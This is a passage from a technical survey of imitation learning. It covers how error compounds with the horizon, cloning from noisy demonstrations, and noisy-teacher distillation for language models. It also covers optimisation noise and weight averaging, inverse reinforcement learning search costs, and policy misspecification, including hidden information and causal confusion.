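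They use a constructed task to show that the rate is the best possible. After each correct action, the next state is drawn afresh, usually a common state and occasionally one of several rare ones, each with probability 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of demonstrations. Any wrong action leads to a dead end with no further reward. Suppose there are ten rare states, two actions, 1,000 demonstrations and 100 decisions. At each step, the learner has a chance of about 0.0037 of meeting a rare state that the demonstrations never showed at that step, and it then guesses wrong half the time. Its expected loss is nearly 9 of the 100 points.

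Now suppose the expert uses the same rule at every step of the episode, and the learner knows this. The learner can then use demonstrations of each step to learn what to do at all the others, so the same demonstrations give it 100,000 states to learn from rather than 1,000 for each step. Every rare state appears about 100 times, and the loss nearly disappears, even though the dead end is as severe as before.

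| Policy | Reward | What the learner has | Gap, deterministic expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared across steps | At most 1 in total | Demonstrations | ln\|Π\| / n |
| Shared across steps | Up to 1 per decision | Demonstrations | H ln\|Π\| / n |
| Separate table for each step | Up to 1 per decision | Demonstrations | \|S\|H² / n |
| Separate table for each step | Up to 1 per decision | Demonstrations and known dynamics | \|S\|H^(3/2) / n |

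(The entries leave out constants and the dependence on δ.)

The last row is for MIMIC-MD, an algorithm that Rajaraman and colleagues designed for learners that know how actions change the state. It splits the demonstrations in half and copies the expert in every state that appears in the first half. From the second half, it estimates how often the expert reaches each state and action after passing through a state absent from the first half. It then chooses its behaviour in the missing states so that its own frequencies, computed from the known dynamics, match these estimates. Maximum likelihood cannot make this choice, because all policies that agree with the recorded actions make the demonstrations equally probable, whatever they do in other states.

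For H = 100, replacing H² by H^(3/2) cuts the rate by a factor of ten. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) proved in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* that no algorithm can improve on H^(3/2) once there are three or more states, and that MIMIC-MD runs in polynomial time. They explain that a learner that knows the dynamics can plan how to recover from a mistake. Knowing that the expert is optimal also helps. With three states and a reward only at the end, that knowledge allows a rate of about 1/n, independent of the horizon, whereas without it no algorithm can guarantee better than order √H/n. If the dynamics are unknown, an optimal expert is no easier to imitate in the worst case.

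### Varying the horizon in experiments

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by cloning neural-network experts over episodes of different lengths. The imitator had the same architecture as the expert, so the expert was realizable, and they rescaled rewards to keep the expert's average at or below 1. In Walker2d, a simulated stick figure that earns reward for walking, the gap between expert and imitator did not depend on episode length. In the Atari game BeamRider, the gap shrank slightly as episodes got longer.

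The result was different in a task where a small language model receives a string of opening and closing brackets of several types and has to close the open ones in the right order. The gap grew with the length of the string. Foster and colleagues attribute this growth to ln|Π|, since longer strings need a more complex expert. As evidence, they show that the product of the weight norms in the expert's network rises with H. In a simple car-racing task, that product rose much less and the gap grew only mildly. The explanation is reasonable, but the weight norms describe the network that training found, which may be more complex than the task requires.

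### Continuous actions

The theorem gives no useful guarantee for tasks with real-valued actions, such as Walker2d, where each action consists of six real numbers. A learner almost never outputs exactly the same numbers as a deterministic expert, so the first disagreement comes at the first decision, D² takes its maximum value of 2, and the bound exceeds the whole return. How well the learner performs in these tasks depends on whether small errors stay small.

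More demonstrations may not reduce a learner's error. Suppose action u changes a position x to 2x + u, and the expert always chooses u = −2x, which returns x to zero. If all demonstrations start at zero, they contain only x = 0 and u = 0. A learner that always chooses u = 0.001 fits them almost perfectly, but starting from zero, its position is about 1 after ten steps and more than 1,000 after twenty. More demonstrations starting at zero would not prevent this, because none would include the expert's response to a nonzero position.

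*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) makes a similar informal argument that some dependence on the horizon may be unavoidable, because fitting the expert's recorded actions ensures a match only around the expert's own trajectories. One of the two remedies in its title is exploration during data collection. In the example, small disturbances to x during the demonstrations would reveal that the expert responds with −2x, and a learner that has learned this slope corrects its own errors. The other remedy, action chunking, has the policy choose a short sequence of actions before it observes the state again. This can help when disturbances die out on their own. Here it would do harm, because the displacement doubles at every step until the learner's next observation.

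Another approach is to round actions to a finite set of values. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows that log-loss cloning then recovers a bound of order ln(|Π|/δ)/n on the squared Hellinger distance, again with no explicit horizon. But this distance is to the expert with rounded actions, so the bound doesn't include the loss from rounding. In the example that loss is harmless. If the expert rounds −2x to the nearest 0.1, the position stays within 0.05 of zero after the first decision, because each new action responds to the current position. The data needed also grows fairly slowly as the rounding gets finer. For a table of states, ln|Π| is proportional to the logarithm of the number of actions, so going from 16 values to 256 only doubles it.

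None of this explains why the Walker2d curve is flat. The simulated walker may already pass through enough nearby states for the demonstrations to show how the expert recovers, but the experiment did not test that.

### When the demonstrations contain mistakes

So far, every recorded action has been one that the expert intended. Sriraman and colleagues ask what happens when the learner sees only a corrupted version of the expert,

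π_η = (1 − η) π_E + η ν,

but has to compete with the clean π_E. At each decision, with probability η, an action from some noise distribution ν replaces the expert's. The model is meant for human text with slips in it, and for teacher models that sample a bad token now and then during a long chain of reasoning.

Plain cloning of noisy demonstrations converges to the noisy expert, so part of the gap remains however much data there is. In the four-term split, this part is objective mismatch. A learner that knows η and ν can do better by searching for the policy whose noisy version best explains the demonstrations. With enough data it finds the clean expert, but it may need a very large amount. If one wrong action leads the episode into states the clean expert never visits, the share of demonstrations still on the clean path after H decisions is (1 − η)^H. For η = 0.05 and H = 100 that is 0.6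 per cent, so only about six of 1,000 demonstrations show what the expert does at the end of the task.

Sriraman and colleagues prove that the squared distance to the clean expert can exceed the squared distance between the noisy versions by a factor of order (1 − η)^(−H), and that no offline method can avoid this growth in general. This holds even when the expert is deterministic and the learner knows the noise exactly. The last column of the table gives the corresponding factor for a learner that can query the noisy expert in states the learner itself reaches. All entries omit constants.

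| Noise η | Offline, H = 20 | Offline, H = 100 | Offline, H = 500 | With queries, any H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 152 | 1.02 |
| 0.05 | 2.8 | 169 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 1.11 |
| 0.2 | 87 | 4.9 × 10⁹ | 2.8 × 10⁴⁸ | 1.56 |

The change occurs at about η = 1/H, which is an average of one corrupted decision per episode. Below this rate, most of the data is usable and the factor is less than about 3. Well above it, offline learning is infeasible for long tasks.

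Queries help because the learner's actions determine the next state, not the noisy expert's, so a corrupted answer spoils only one label and not the rest of the episode. The last column also requires that, wherever the policies use an action, ν does not give it far more probability than they do. Deterministic policies always meet this condition. Without it, a factor of √H appears and the bound involves the square root of the distance.

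Their algorithm NAIL (Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning) gives every policy in the class a weight, equal at the start. In each round it acts with the weighted mixture and asks the noisy expert for an action in every state it visits. It then multiplies each policy's weight by the probability which that policy, with the known noise added, gave to the answers, raised to the power 1/H. The output is the mixture from a randomly chosen round. For an expected squared distance of ε to the clean expert, it needs a number of rounds of order

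H² ln|Π| / (ε²(1 − η)²).

This grows polynomially with the horizon H, while its offline counterpart grows exponentially. Sriraman and colleagues show that at least one factor of H is necessary in general. Keeping a weight for every policy is impossible with neural networks, so their experiments use gradient descent on a related loss.

In practice nobody knows η and ν, and some noise is then impossible to distinguish from the expert. If the corruption replaces the expert's action with the same wrong action 60 per cent of the time, the wrong action looks like the expert's choice. Sriraman and colleagues rule this out by assuming a deterministic expert, a noise level of at most α, and noise that gives no single action a probability above ρ. The expert's action then has probability at least 1 − α and any other at most αρ, so the expert's action is the most common one whenever α(1 + ρ) < 1. A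 variant called NAILGUN relies on this and needs on the order of ln|Π| / (ε(1 − α(1 + ρ))²) rounds, regardless of the horizon. If no wrong action gets more than 1 per cent of the noise, NAILGUN can tolerate even α = 0.9, but it needs about 120 times as many rounds as it would without noise.

### Noisy teachers for language models

Sriraman and colleagues compared cloning with on-policy distillation, in which a student model generates text and a teacher model evaluates each token given the student's preceding text. Standard distillation samples the student's text at random, while their NAIL versions always continue with the student's most probable token. Both have a forward form, which trains the student to predict tokens sampled from the teacher, and a reverse form, which scores tokens sampled from the student by their probability under the teacher.

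In the first task, a one-layer transformer adds 31 numbers modulo 7 and writes down each running sum. The expert is almost perfectly accurate. In the noisy condition, each token has a 0.2 probability of being replaced by a random digit, and everything after the first error is random. The random digit is correct one time in seven, so a trajectory stays clean with probability (1 − 0.2 × 6/7)³¹, or about 0.3 per cent. About 9,000 of the 3 million demonstrations available for cloning are therefore clean.

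With a clean expert, cloning learned fastest, as the theory predicts. With the noisy one, both versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy, while cloning and both standard forms of distillation learned nothing even after a million interactions. Querying the teacher was therefore not enough by itself. The design of the noise contributed heavily to this result. The teacher's answers also become random after the *student's* first error, which penalises any method that samples the student's text. Standard forward distillation stayed near chance even at η = 0. The contrast between NAIL and cloning therefore supports the theory more directly than the one between NAIL and standard distillation.

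Cloning's results were less clear-cut with shorter sums and lower noise levels. In some intermediate settings, a little noise improved cloning or sped it up, probably because the recordings then included states off the expert's usual path. Exploration gave the same benefit in the continuous case, but here it arose by accident and disappeared with longer or noisier sequences.

The second task was GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The teacher was Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, and the student was Gemma 3 with 270 million. Before training, the student solved 9.09 per cent of the problems. Noise here means a higher sampling temperature, which flattens the teacher's probabilities. The teacher solved 59.89 per cent at temperature 1, but at temperature 4 it produced degenerate text and solved none. All methods used the same 400,000 training problems, which came from another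 collection.

With the temperature-1 teacher, every interactive method clearly beat cloning, and the two forward forms reached roughly 40 per cent. Noise is only one possible explanation for that advantage, since the student is much smaller than the teacher and probably cannot represent it, and even this "clean" teacher solved only 53.64 per cent of the training problems. With the temperature-4 teacher, cloning and standard distillation ended at zero, below the untrained student. Sriraman and colleagues describe only the reverse form of NAIL as effective in the main text, but their appendix shows both forms rising above 9.09 per cent. It makes sense that a teacher with no correct answers can still improve a student, because raising the temperature doesn't change the ranking of the teacher's next-token probabilities. Given a sensible piece of text, its most probable next token is the same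 as before.

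## Error from imperfect search

Optimisation error arises when training ends at a policy π̂ other than π_n, the policy that optimises the objective given the demonstrations. In behaviour cloning, the search is gradient descent on a supervised loss. Inverse reinforcement learning nests two searches, an outer one that updates the reward and an inner one that updates the policy by reinforcement learning.

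*Provably and Practically Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines an error for each search. The outer error compares the rewards actually used with the best fixed reward chosen in hindsight. It is how much better that fixed reward would have separated the expert from the learner's successive policies. The inner error is how far the learned Q-function is from the minimum of its training objective.

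Two cloned networks with almost the same loss can earn very different returns, so the search may be harder than the usually smooth fall in loss suggests.

### Swings in return at a steady loss

In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) tried to remove every source of error except the search. Their main task was Walker2d, with a deterministic expert and deterministic physics. They recorded 1,000 expert episodes of 1,000 decisions each, using 900 for training and 100 for validation. The standard learner had four layers of 1,024 units and the expert had two layers of 128, so the learner could represent the expert exactly. They trained the learner with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on random batches of 32 examples, and tested each checkpoint, a saved copy of the network, from the same 20 starting positions.

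The average return could change by more than half its maximum from one update to the next, while the loss changed by less than 1 per cent of its range. The table gives the spread between the best and worst checkpoints in the middle half of training, as a share of the expert's return. Each figure is the median of three runs.

| Training | Standard network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.19 | 0.56 |
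| Fresh demonstrations at every update | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Dropout of 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Faster decay of the learning rate | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Averaged weights | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Fresh demonstrations did not remove the swings, so a shortage of data cannot be their only cause. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to limit overfitting, did not help either. Reducing the noise in the updates, by averaging or by lowering the learning rate sooner, did work. Larger batches also helped, but they need more computation per update.

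By default, the learning rate decayed to zero over the run, and the final checkpoints in the first two rows matched the expert's return. Training with 900 demonstrations and a full decay therefore left almost no optimisation error. The swings matter if an engineer stops training midway or keeps the learning rate constant. With 500 demonstrations and a constant rate, the final return was 0.89 for the standard network and 0.60 for the transformer.

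### Why feedback amplifies gradient noise

Each batch gives a slightly different gradient, so the weights keep changing as long as the learning rate is above zero. These changes barely affect any single predicted action, but their effects can add up over an episode.

Suppose the expert's actions keep a small displacement constant. A tiny gradient step can be the only difference between a learner that makes the displacement grow by 1 per cent at each decision and one that makes it shrink by 1 per cent. Their errors on the expert's states are equally large, so their squared-error loss is the same. After 1,000 decisions, however, the first learner has multiplied the displacement by about 21,000, while the second has almost eliminated it.

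Block and colleagues call this gradient variance amplification, and they prove that the lost return can grow exponentially with the horizon. The swings did not appear when they trained clones in linear systems on the edge of stability, but they did appear once the task had a cliff, a point beyond which the reward collapses. In Walker2d, that point is presumably where the walker falls over.

In their one-parameter model of a cliff, θ is the distance from the best parameter value, the loss is θ²/2, and the gradient noise has variance 1. With a constant learning rate η, θ settles into random movement around zero with variance η/(2 − η). For η = 0.02, the standard deviation is about 0.1. If the return collapses whenever θ is more than 0.1 from zero, about 32 per cent of checkpoints fail, even though the average loss is only 0.005.

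### Averaging the weights

An exponential moving average keeps a second copy of the weights and updates it after every training step:

average ← (1 − γ) · average + γ · current weights.

The averaged copy of the weights does not affect training, and the engineer deploys it in place of the latest weights. In the cliff example, with γ = 0.001, the typical distance from the best value falls to about 0.022. The averaged policy then goes over the cliff at about five checkpoints in a million.

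The benefit depends on how much of the gap comes from the search. These are final returns for the standard Walker2d network, again as a share of the expert's:

| Demonstrations | Constant rate | Constant rate, averaged | Decaying rate | Decaying rate, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 500 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

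With 10 demonstrations, neither averaging nor decay improves the return much, because there is too little data to identify a good policy. With 200, averaging recovers 0.25 of the expert's return with a constant learning rate, but decay alone recovers all of it. In Block and colleagues' results on HalfCheetah, another simulated runner, the standard network's final return fell from 0.60 to 0.54 with averaging, so their report that averaging never hurt performance is slightly too strong.

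*Echo* (2026) found that averaging an auxiliary policy had mixed effects in online reinforcement learning. It raised the final return by 210 on Hopper and 369 on Ant but lowered it by 687 on Walker. In this setting, averaging also changed the value function's training targets, so the result is weak evidence about averaging a finished clone.

Language models show a similar sensitivity. Block and colleagues trained a 270-million-parameter model on short synthetic stories and had it complete 4,000 openings, always choosing the most probable token. Two consecutive versions of the model gave different completions for 89 per cent of the openings around update 5,000 and for 53 per cent around update 15,000. With averaged weights, the figures were 4.9 and 1.1 per cent. Different stories can be equally good, so these figures measure instability, not a loss of quality.

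Early in training, averaged weights lag behind the latest weights because the average includes older weights that are further from the minimum. *EMA Without the Lag* (Block and Zhang, 2025) analyses this on a quadratic loss. With one parameter, curvature a and no noise, the latest weights after time T are at e^(−aT) of the starting distance from the minimum, while a plain average over the whole run is at (1 − e^(−aT))/(aT) of that distance. At aT = 1, these are 37 and 63 per cent respectively. Adding (θ_T − θ_0)/(aT) to the average, where θ_0 and θ_T are the first and latest weights, cancels this lag exactly.

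Calculating the curvature of a real network takes too much computation, so the BEMA method replaces 1/(aT) with a preset decreasing factor. In fine-tuning experiments on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, BEMA improved scores on reading and mathematics questions sooner than plain averaging did and reached better results.

The evidence from physical robots is less clear. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) reports 930 trials in which a low-cost arm had to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket. Four copies of a policy called SmolVLA were trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different random seeds. They started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten trials, although their errors on held-out demonstrations differed by only about 1 per cent. Across all dataset sizes, the differences between SmolVLA seeds were somewhat larger than chance would explain (p =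 0.04).

Cowling also compared 11 pairs of policies with and without averaging. In most pairs, the two policies performed about the same. In two pairs, the averaged policies started moving in 12 of 20 trials, compared with 2 of 20 for the others. Averaging may not be the cause, because the policies in each pair came from separate training runs and were tested on different days.

### The cost of searching under a learned reward

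Inverse reinforcement learning trains the policy in the environment, so training accounts for the learner's own mistakes. But each round contains a reinforcement-learning problem, which can take extremely long to solve. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a tree. Each decision chooses a branch, each episode ends at a leaf, and only one leaf has a reward. The expert reaches it by always going left.

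A tree with two actions at each of 20 decisions has 1,048,576 leaves. If only one leaf has a reward, an episode that ends at any other leaf earns zero and doesn't show where the reward is. A learner that starts at the root and never repeats a path needs about 524,000 episodes on average to find the reward, or about 537 million with 30 decisions. Swamy and colleagues prove that standard inverse reinforcement learning can need on the order of |A|^H interactions to get within half of the best possible return, where |A| is the number of actions and H is the number of decisions.

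The outer loop can add to this error by directing the learner to the wrong leaf. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a learned reward that marks both the expert's leaf and a spurious one elsewhere in the tree. The learner then searches for rewards unrelated to the task.

Yet a single demonstration shows the whole path to the rewarded leaf, so a cloned policy could copy it. The method needs an exponential amount of search because it turns a fairly easy imitation problem into a series of hard search problems and ignores the demonstrated path when solving them.

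### Practising from the expert's states

Swamy and colleagues avoid this long search by starting practice episodes from states in the demonstrations. In the tree, the learner starts at the expert's last decision and tries both branches. It then moves back one decision, tries both branches there and follows what it has already learned to the end. Working back to the root takes 2 × 20 = 40 episodes instead of hundreds of thousands.

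This procedure would miss a spurious reward in a distant part of the tree, but that does no harm, because the learner only has to do as well as the expert under each reward, not find the best policy for it. If the expert is realizable, some policy in the class can match it.

Their algorithm MMDP (Moment Matching by Dynamic Programming) works backwards in this way and learns a separate policy for each decision. To reach error ε, each of its H rounds needs on the order of

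ln(|Π||F|/δ) · H³|A|² / ε²

interactions, where |F| is the number of candidate reward functions. A second algorithm, NRMM (No-Regret Moment Matching), trains a single policy for all decisions and needs the same order of interactions per round.

The drawback is that errors compound again. Both algorithms train on the expert's states, so an average training error of ε can reduce the return by εH². Suppose a policy makes a fatal mistake with probability 0.1 at the first of 100 decisions and is perfect afterwards. Its error is only 0.001 when averaged over starting points throughout the episode. But every real episode begins at the first decision, so the policy loses 0.1 × 100 = 10 points on average.

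FILTER (Fast Inverted Loop Training via Expert Resets) therefore starts each episode from an expert state with probability α, and normally otherwise. The bound on the gap is the smaller of εH² and ε_RL·H, where ε_RL is the error from normal starts. This bound does not show that mixing the two kinds of start makes either error small, and Swamy and colleagues say that a stronger guarantee is difficult to prove.

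FILTER was tested on five simulated tasks with 25 demonstrations each. In the locomotion tasks, random actions sometimes replaced the learner's choices, because plain cloning would otherwise have matched the expert. FILTER found good policies faster than standard inverse reinforcement learning on four of the five tasks. For locomotion, starting practice episodes from expert states half the time (α = 0.5) worked better than always doing so (α = 1). Always doing so worked best in the mazes, where the main difficulty is finding the way.

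Starting from arbitrary states usually requires a simulator. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) avoids the need for one by adding the expert's recorded transitions to the learner's stored experience. The learner can then find out which states are valuable without first reaching them. The method also uses the expert's next action to estimate the value of expert states. It sped up learning on standard locomotion tasks.

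OPT-AIL, a 2024 algorithm by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, also needs no resets. It favours Q-functions that predict a high return from the starting state, which encourages the learner to try unfamiliar actions. The number of interactions it needs is a polynomial in the horizon multiplied by a measure of how hard the environment is to explore. That measure can itself be exponential in the horizon, so this bound is consistent with the tree result. For problems small enough to list in a table, comparable bounds grow with the number of states, and the 20-decision tree has about two million states.

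All of this assumes that the learner can do what the expert does from the demonstrated states. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues point out that a learner that cannot may practise from states it could never reach by itself.

### How accurate the search must be

When the search succeeds, adversarial imitation can need few demonstrations. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies a version called TV-AIL, which compares how often the learner and the recorded expert visit each state and take each action at each decision, and minimises the sum of the absolute differences. With one demonstration of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and 1,000 decisions per episode, cloning trailed the expert by about 2,543 points and TV-AIL by 33.

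To explain this, they analyse tasks with good and bad states. Only the expert's action leads from one good state to another, and a learner that enters a bad state never gets out. The learner knows the dynamics. Suppose an episode has two decisions and starts in good state 1 or 2 with equal probability, but both demonstrations start in state 1. Cloning has to guess in state 2, so it errs in a quarter of episodes and loses 0.5 points on average.

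TV-AIL can recover the missing action. If β is the probability of taking the expert's action in state 2 at the first decision, the total matching loss is 2 − β. The first decision contributes 1 regardless of β, but a wrong action there raises the loss at the second decision by putting the learner in a bad state that the expert never visits. The loss is lowest at β = 1, so the learner copies the expert in a state that the demonstrations do not cover.

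For this class of tasks, the gap of an exact minimiser is at most of order min{1, √(|S|/n)}, with |S| states and n demonstrations, regardless of the horizon. If the search stops within ε of the minimum matching loss, the bound grows by

ε′ = 8ε / c.

Here c measures how reliably the learned policy moves among good states. After the expert's action is taken in one good state, there is some probability of being in a second good state at a given later time. The Constant c is the smallest such probability over all pairs of good states and all pairs of times.

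The guarantee can still depend on the horizon through c. Suppose the policy has a 1 per cent chance of falling at each decision. Its chance of not falling over 999 further decisions is about 0.00004, so ε′ is more than 180,000 times ε. The guarantee is therefore independent of the horizon only if the search finds a policy that already makes very few mistakes.

Xu and colleagues measured ε/c in a task with 19 good states and one bad one. The ratio stayed between 0.42 and 0.44 as the horizon rose from 100 to 2,000, and the actual gap stayed near 0.7 points. Because c cannot exceed 1/19 with 19 good states, ε was at most about 0.023. The matching loss was about 1,900 at a horizon of 1,000, so an ε this small means the search was very precise. Xu and colleagues leave open why gradient methods find such good solutions.

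### What more computation can buy

More computation can bring π̂ closer to π_n, but it cannot improve π_n. In a second example from Xu and colleagues, the task has one decision and two equally likely states, and the expert's action earns one point in each. Of ten demonstrations, four start in the first state and six in the second. The expert's policy has a matching loss of 0.2, but so does a policy that takes the wrong action 20 per cent of the time in the first state and earns 0.1 less. Both policies minimise the loss exactly, so further optimisation cannot distinguish between them. Cloning the same ten demonstrations would give the right action in both states.

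The cloning objective can favour the worse action, as in an example from Swamy and colleagues. A learner moves along three rows and earns a point for each decision it spends in the top two. The expert stays in the middle row. Suppose the learner's policy for the second decision mistakenly moves down with probability 0.1. If the learner copies the expert's first decision perfectly, it stays in the middle row and loses about 9.9 points on average over 100 decisions. Moving up first would make the later slip harmless, but cloning penalises that move because the expert never made it. Practising with the flawed second decision would show the learner that moving up first is better.

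Stopping the search early can raise the return. In the Walker2d experiments with 50 demonstrations and a decaying learning rate, the standard network's best checkpoint reached 72% of the expert's return, and its last checkpoint reached 55%. The optimisation error of the best checkpoint may therefore have been negative, although picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates the difference.

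The validation loss would not have identified that checkpoint, because its lowest value and its final value were both 0.041. Validation loss can also rise while a policy's actions become more accurate. Cowling trained two types of policy to remove noise from corrupted actions and saved checkpoints throughout training. Their held-out loss was lowest at the first checkpoint and then rose two- to fivefold, while the error in the actions they produced fell by up to 29 per cent with larger datasets. Cowling cites an earlier robot-learning study, robomimic, in which the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss could perform 50 to 100 per cent worse than the best one. An engineer who wants to gain from stopping early therefore needs to run the checkpoints on the task and score them.

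## When the policy class cannot represent the expert

When Π does not contain the expert's policy, it is usually because the learner senses less than the expert, has a less capable body, remembers less or is a smaller network.

### Where the mismatch comes from

The car that cannot recognise hand gestures at a junction senses less than the driver it imitates, and engineers sometimes create such a mismatch on purpose. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) describes a common recipe in robotics, in which engineers first train an expert in a simulator that supplies the true state, including exact velocities, because learning is much easier with that information. They then train a second policy to imitate this expert from camera images, which are all the real robot will have.

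A robot's body can also prevent it from matching the expert. A humanoid robot that learns to dunk a basketball from human recordings may be unable to jump high enough, and Espinosa-Dice and colleagues suggest that it should learn a layup instead. Even demonstrations from a person steering a robot of the same model may be impossible to copy exactly, because wear and manufacturing faults change the lengths of a robot's links and how it moves. When Espinosa-Dice and colleagues changed the link lengths and joint ranges of simulated robots, behaviour cloning performed consistently poorly.

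A memoryless policy can fail even if its sensors are as good as the expert's. A driver remembers the cyclist who has just passed behind a parked lorry, but the policy has only the current camera frame, which shows just the lorry.

The fourth cause is limited model size, as when a small language model learns from a large one. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) analyses this in a linear model, where the student learns only the part of the teacher's knowledge that the data reveal and the student can represent. Suppose the teacher computes 3x + 4y from two independent inputs and the student can use only x. The student learns 3x and cannot learn the 4y term, whatever data it is trained on.

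A better teacher can make a small student worse. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) proves this for kernel regression, a simple form of curve fitting, and argues that the principle extends to neural networks. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) accepts that the effect also occurs when students learn from a teacher's written reasoning, but questions whether the usual tests show how much it matters in practice.

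### What memory can recover

A policy can sometimes infer hidden information from what it observes. For example, a car that cannot read speed-limit signs might infer the limit from the surrounding traffic. If nothing the car observes depends on the limit, a longer memory does not help. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) uses a hidden speed limit as an example in which imitation is impossible.

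*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies hidden information that stays fixed for a whole episode. In its simplest task, one of five levers is correct throughout the episode. The expert knows which one, but the learner only receives a "right" or "wrong" signal after each pull, and that signal is sometimes false. If the signal is false half the time, it carries no information and no learner can match the expert. At any other error rate, a learner that remembers enough pulls can work out the correct lever, so its early mistakes become negligible in a long episode.

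Behaviour cloning may still fail to use that memory. Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 90 per cent of the time and the signal is false 30 per cent of the time. The learner pulls a lever at random and receives "wrong". The probability that this lever is correct should fall from 20 per cent to

0.3 / (0.3 + 4 × 0.7) ≈ 9.7 per cent.

In the recordings, however, a pull is itself strong evidence, because the expert knows the answer. A cloned policy treats its own random pull in the same way and arrives at

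(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.025 × 0.7) ≈ 79 per cent.

Each further pull of that lever multiplies its odds relative to any other lever by at least 15, whatever the signal. Swamy and colleagues call this latching. In such cases, the cloned learner was still right only one time in five after 2,000 pulls. If the signal is false only 1 per cent of the time, though, a single "wrong" lowers the cloned learner's estimate that the lever is right to about 8 per cent, and it tries another.

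They found the same problem in a simulated runner that had to reach a hidden target speed and could observe only whether it was above or below that speed. A five-step history lowered the return of behaviour cloning but caused no sharp decline in DAgger, which trains on histories that the learner produced.

When the hidden state changes during an episode, the value of memory depends on how it changes. Song and colleagues analyse a sensor that gives an arbitrary reading with probability δ and otherwise identifies the state. If the state evolves without randomness, old readings remain useful. With unlimited data, a total reward of at most 1 and a memory of L readings, they bound the gap by a term of order δ plus

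2H√|S| · (8δ)^(L/2).

For δ = 0.01, 100 states and 100 decisions, the second term is about 1.02 with six readings, which is too large to guarantee anything. It falls to 0.08 with eight readings and 0.007 with ten. The term of order δ remains because the learner has few readings to combine at the start.

If the state is redrawn at random at every step, past readings carry no information about the current state, so a longer memory does not help the learner. If the expert also takes a different action in every state, a learner whose sensor is wrong 1 per cent of the time will deviate from the expert at least once in 100 decisions with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

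Realistic tasks fall between these extremes. Song and colleagues added random motor noise to a simulated humanoid and gave the learner two, three or four recent frames. Extra frames did not improve imitation, but they sometimes improved ordinary reinforcement learning, which searches for the best policy the frames allow rather than copying the expert.

### Causal confusion

Extra information can also make a learner worse, even when it already has all the information it needs. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose camera shows both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The learner may brake because the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

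Suppose a recorded drive of 1,000 frames contains five stops of 20 frames each. A policy that brakes whenever the brake light was on in the previous frame is wrong only in the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, so it matches the driver in 99 per cent of frames. When this policy controls the car, the light is off at the start, so the car never brakes. A policy that brakes for pedestrians and is wrong in 2 per cent of frames fits the recording less well but may drive far better.

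This differs from a lack of capacity, because a network that sees the dashboard can learn to ignore it. Masking the dashboard improves the driving, but it cannot reduce misspecification error because it makes the class smaller. The improvement must come from another term in the split. If Π contains only imperfect policies like the two above, cloning selects the light policy even with unlimited data, and the shortfall is objective mismatch. If Π instead contains the expert's policy, enough recordings of braking reveal that the light policy makes mistakes, and the shortfall is finite-sample or optimisation error. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) similarly argues that researchers have confused causality with covariate shift, and distinguishes easy from hard cases by whether the expert is realizable.

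De Haan and colleagues support this distinction with experiments that trained otherwise identical networks with and without an extra input showing the previous action. In the video game Pong, the extra input lowered the error on held-out demonstrations but also lowered the score in play. In driving results they cite from other researchers, a policy with access to the car's past positions predicted the expert better than one without it, but drove only 54 per cent as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

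To fix this, they train one network with randomly masked inputs, so that it contains a policy for every subset of the inputs. They then choose a subset by asking the expert about states where these policies disagree, or by running the policies and comparing returns. Ten inputs give 1,024 subsets, but far fewer trials can be enough if they estimate the effect of each input separately.

Missing information and causal confusion can occur together. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, simulate a four-legged robot in a maze. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the learner has only a compass that the wind disturbs. Because the wind also affects the task, the learner learns a link between compass readings and turns that fails when the wind changes. Methods that used every input almost never reached the goal. Two methods that left out misleading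 inputs averaged 90 per cent of the expert's success rate across the tasks, although the heading was still hidden. Choosing the inputs requires a diagram of what causes what, which engineers may not have for a real robot.

History can mislead in the same way when something unrecorded affects both states and actions. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, distinguishes variables that only the expert can see from noise that even the expert cannot see. The learner should use history to infer those variables without copying the effects of the noise. One way is to use older parts of the trajectory as an instrument, a quantity that helps predict the current state but is unrelated to the current noise. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025) extends this approach to noise that persists over any number of consecutive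 actions.

### Measuring the distance to the expert

Theorists measure misspecification by the distance from the expert to the closest policy in Π, and three distances are common:

- The L1 distance between state–action distributions, which appears in STILE's bound, runs from 0 to 2.
- The deviation probability is the score from *Learning When to Stop*, the chance of departing from the expert at least once in an episode.
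- The squared Hellinger distance between trajectory distributions, on the scale from 0 to 2, is exactly twice the deviation probability when both policies are deterministic.

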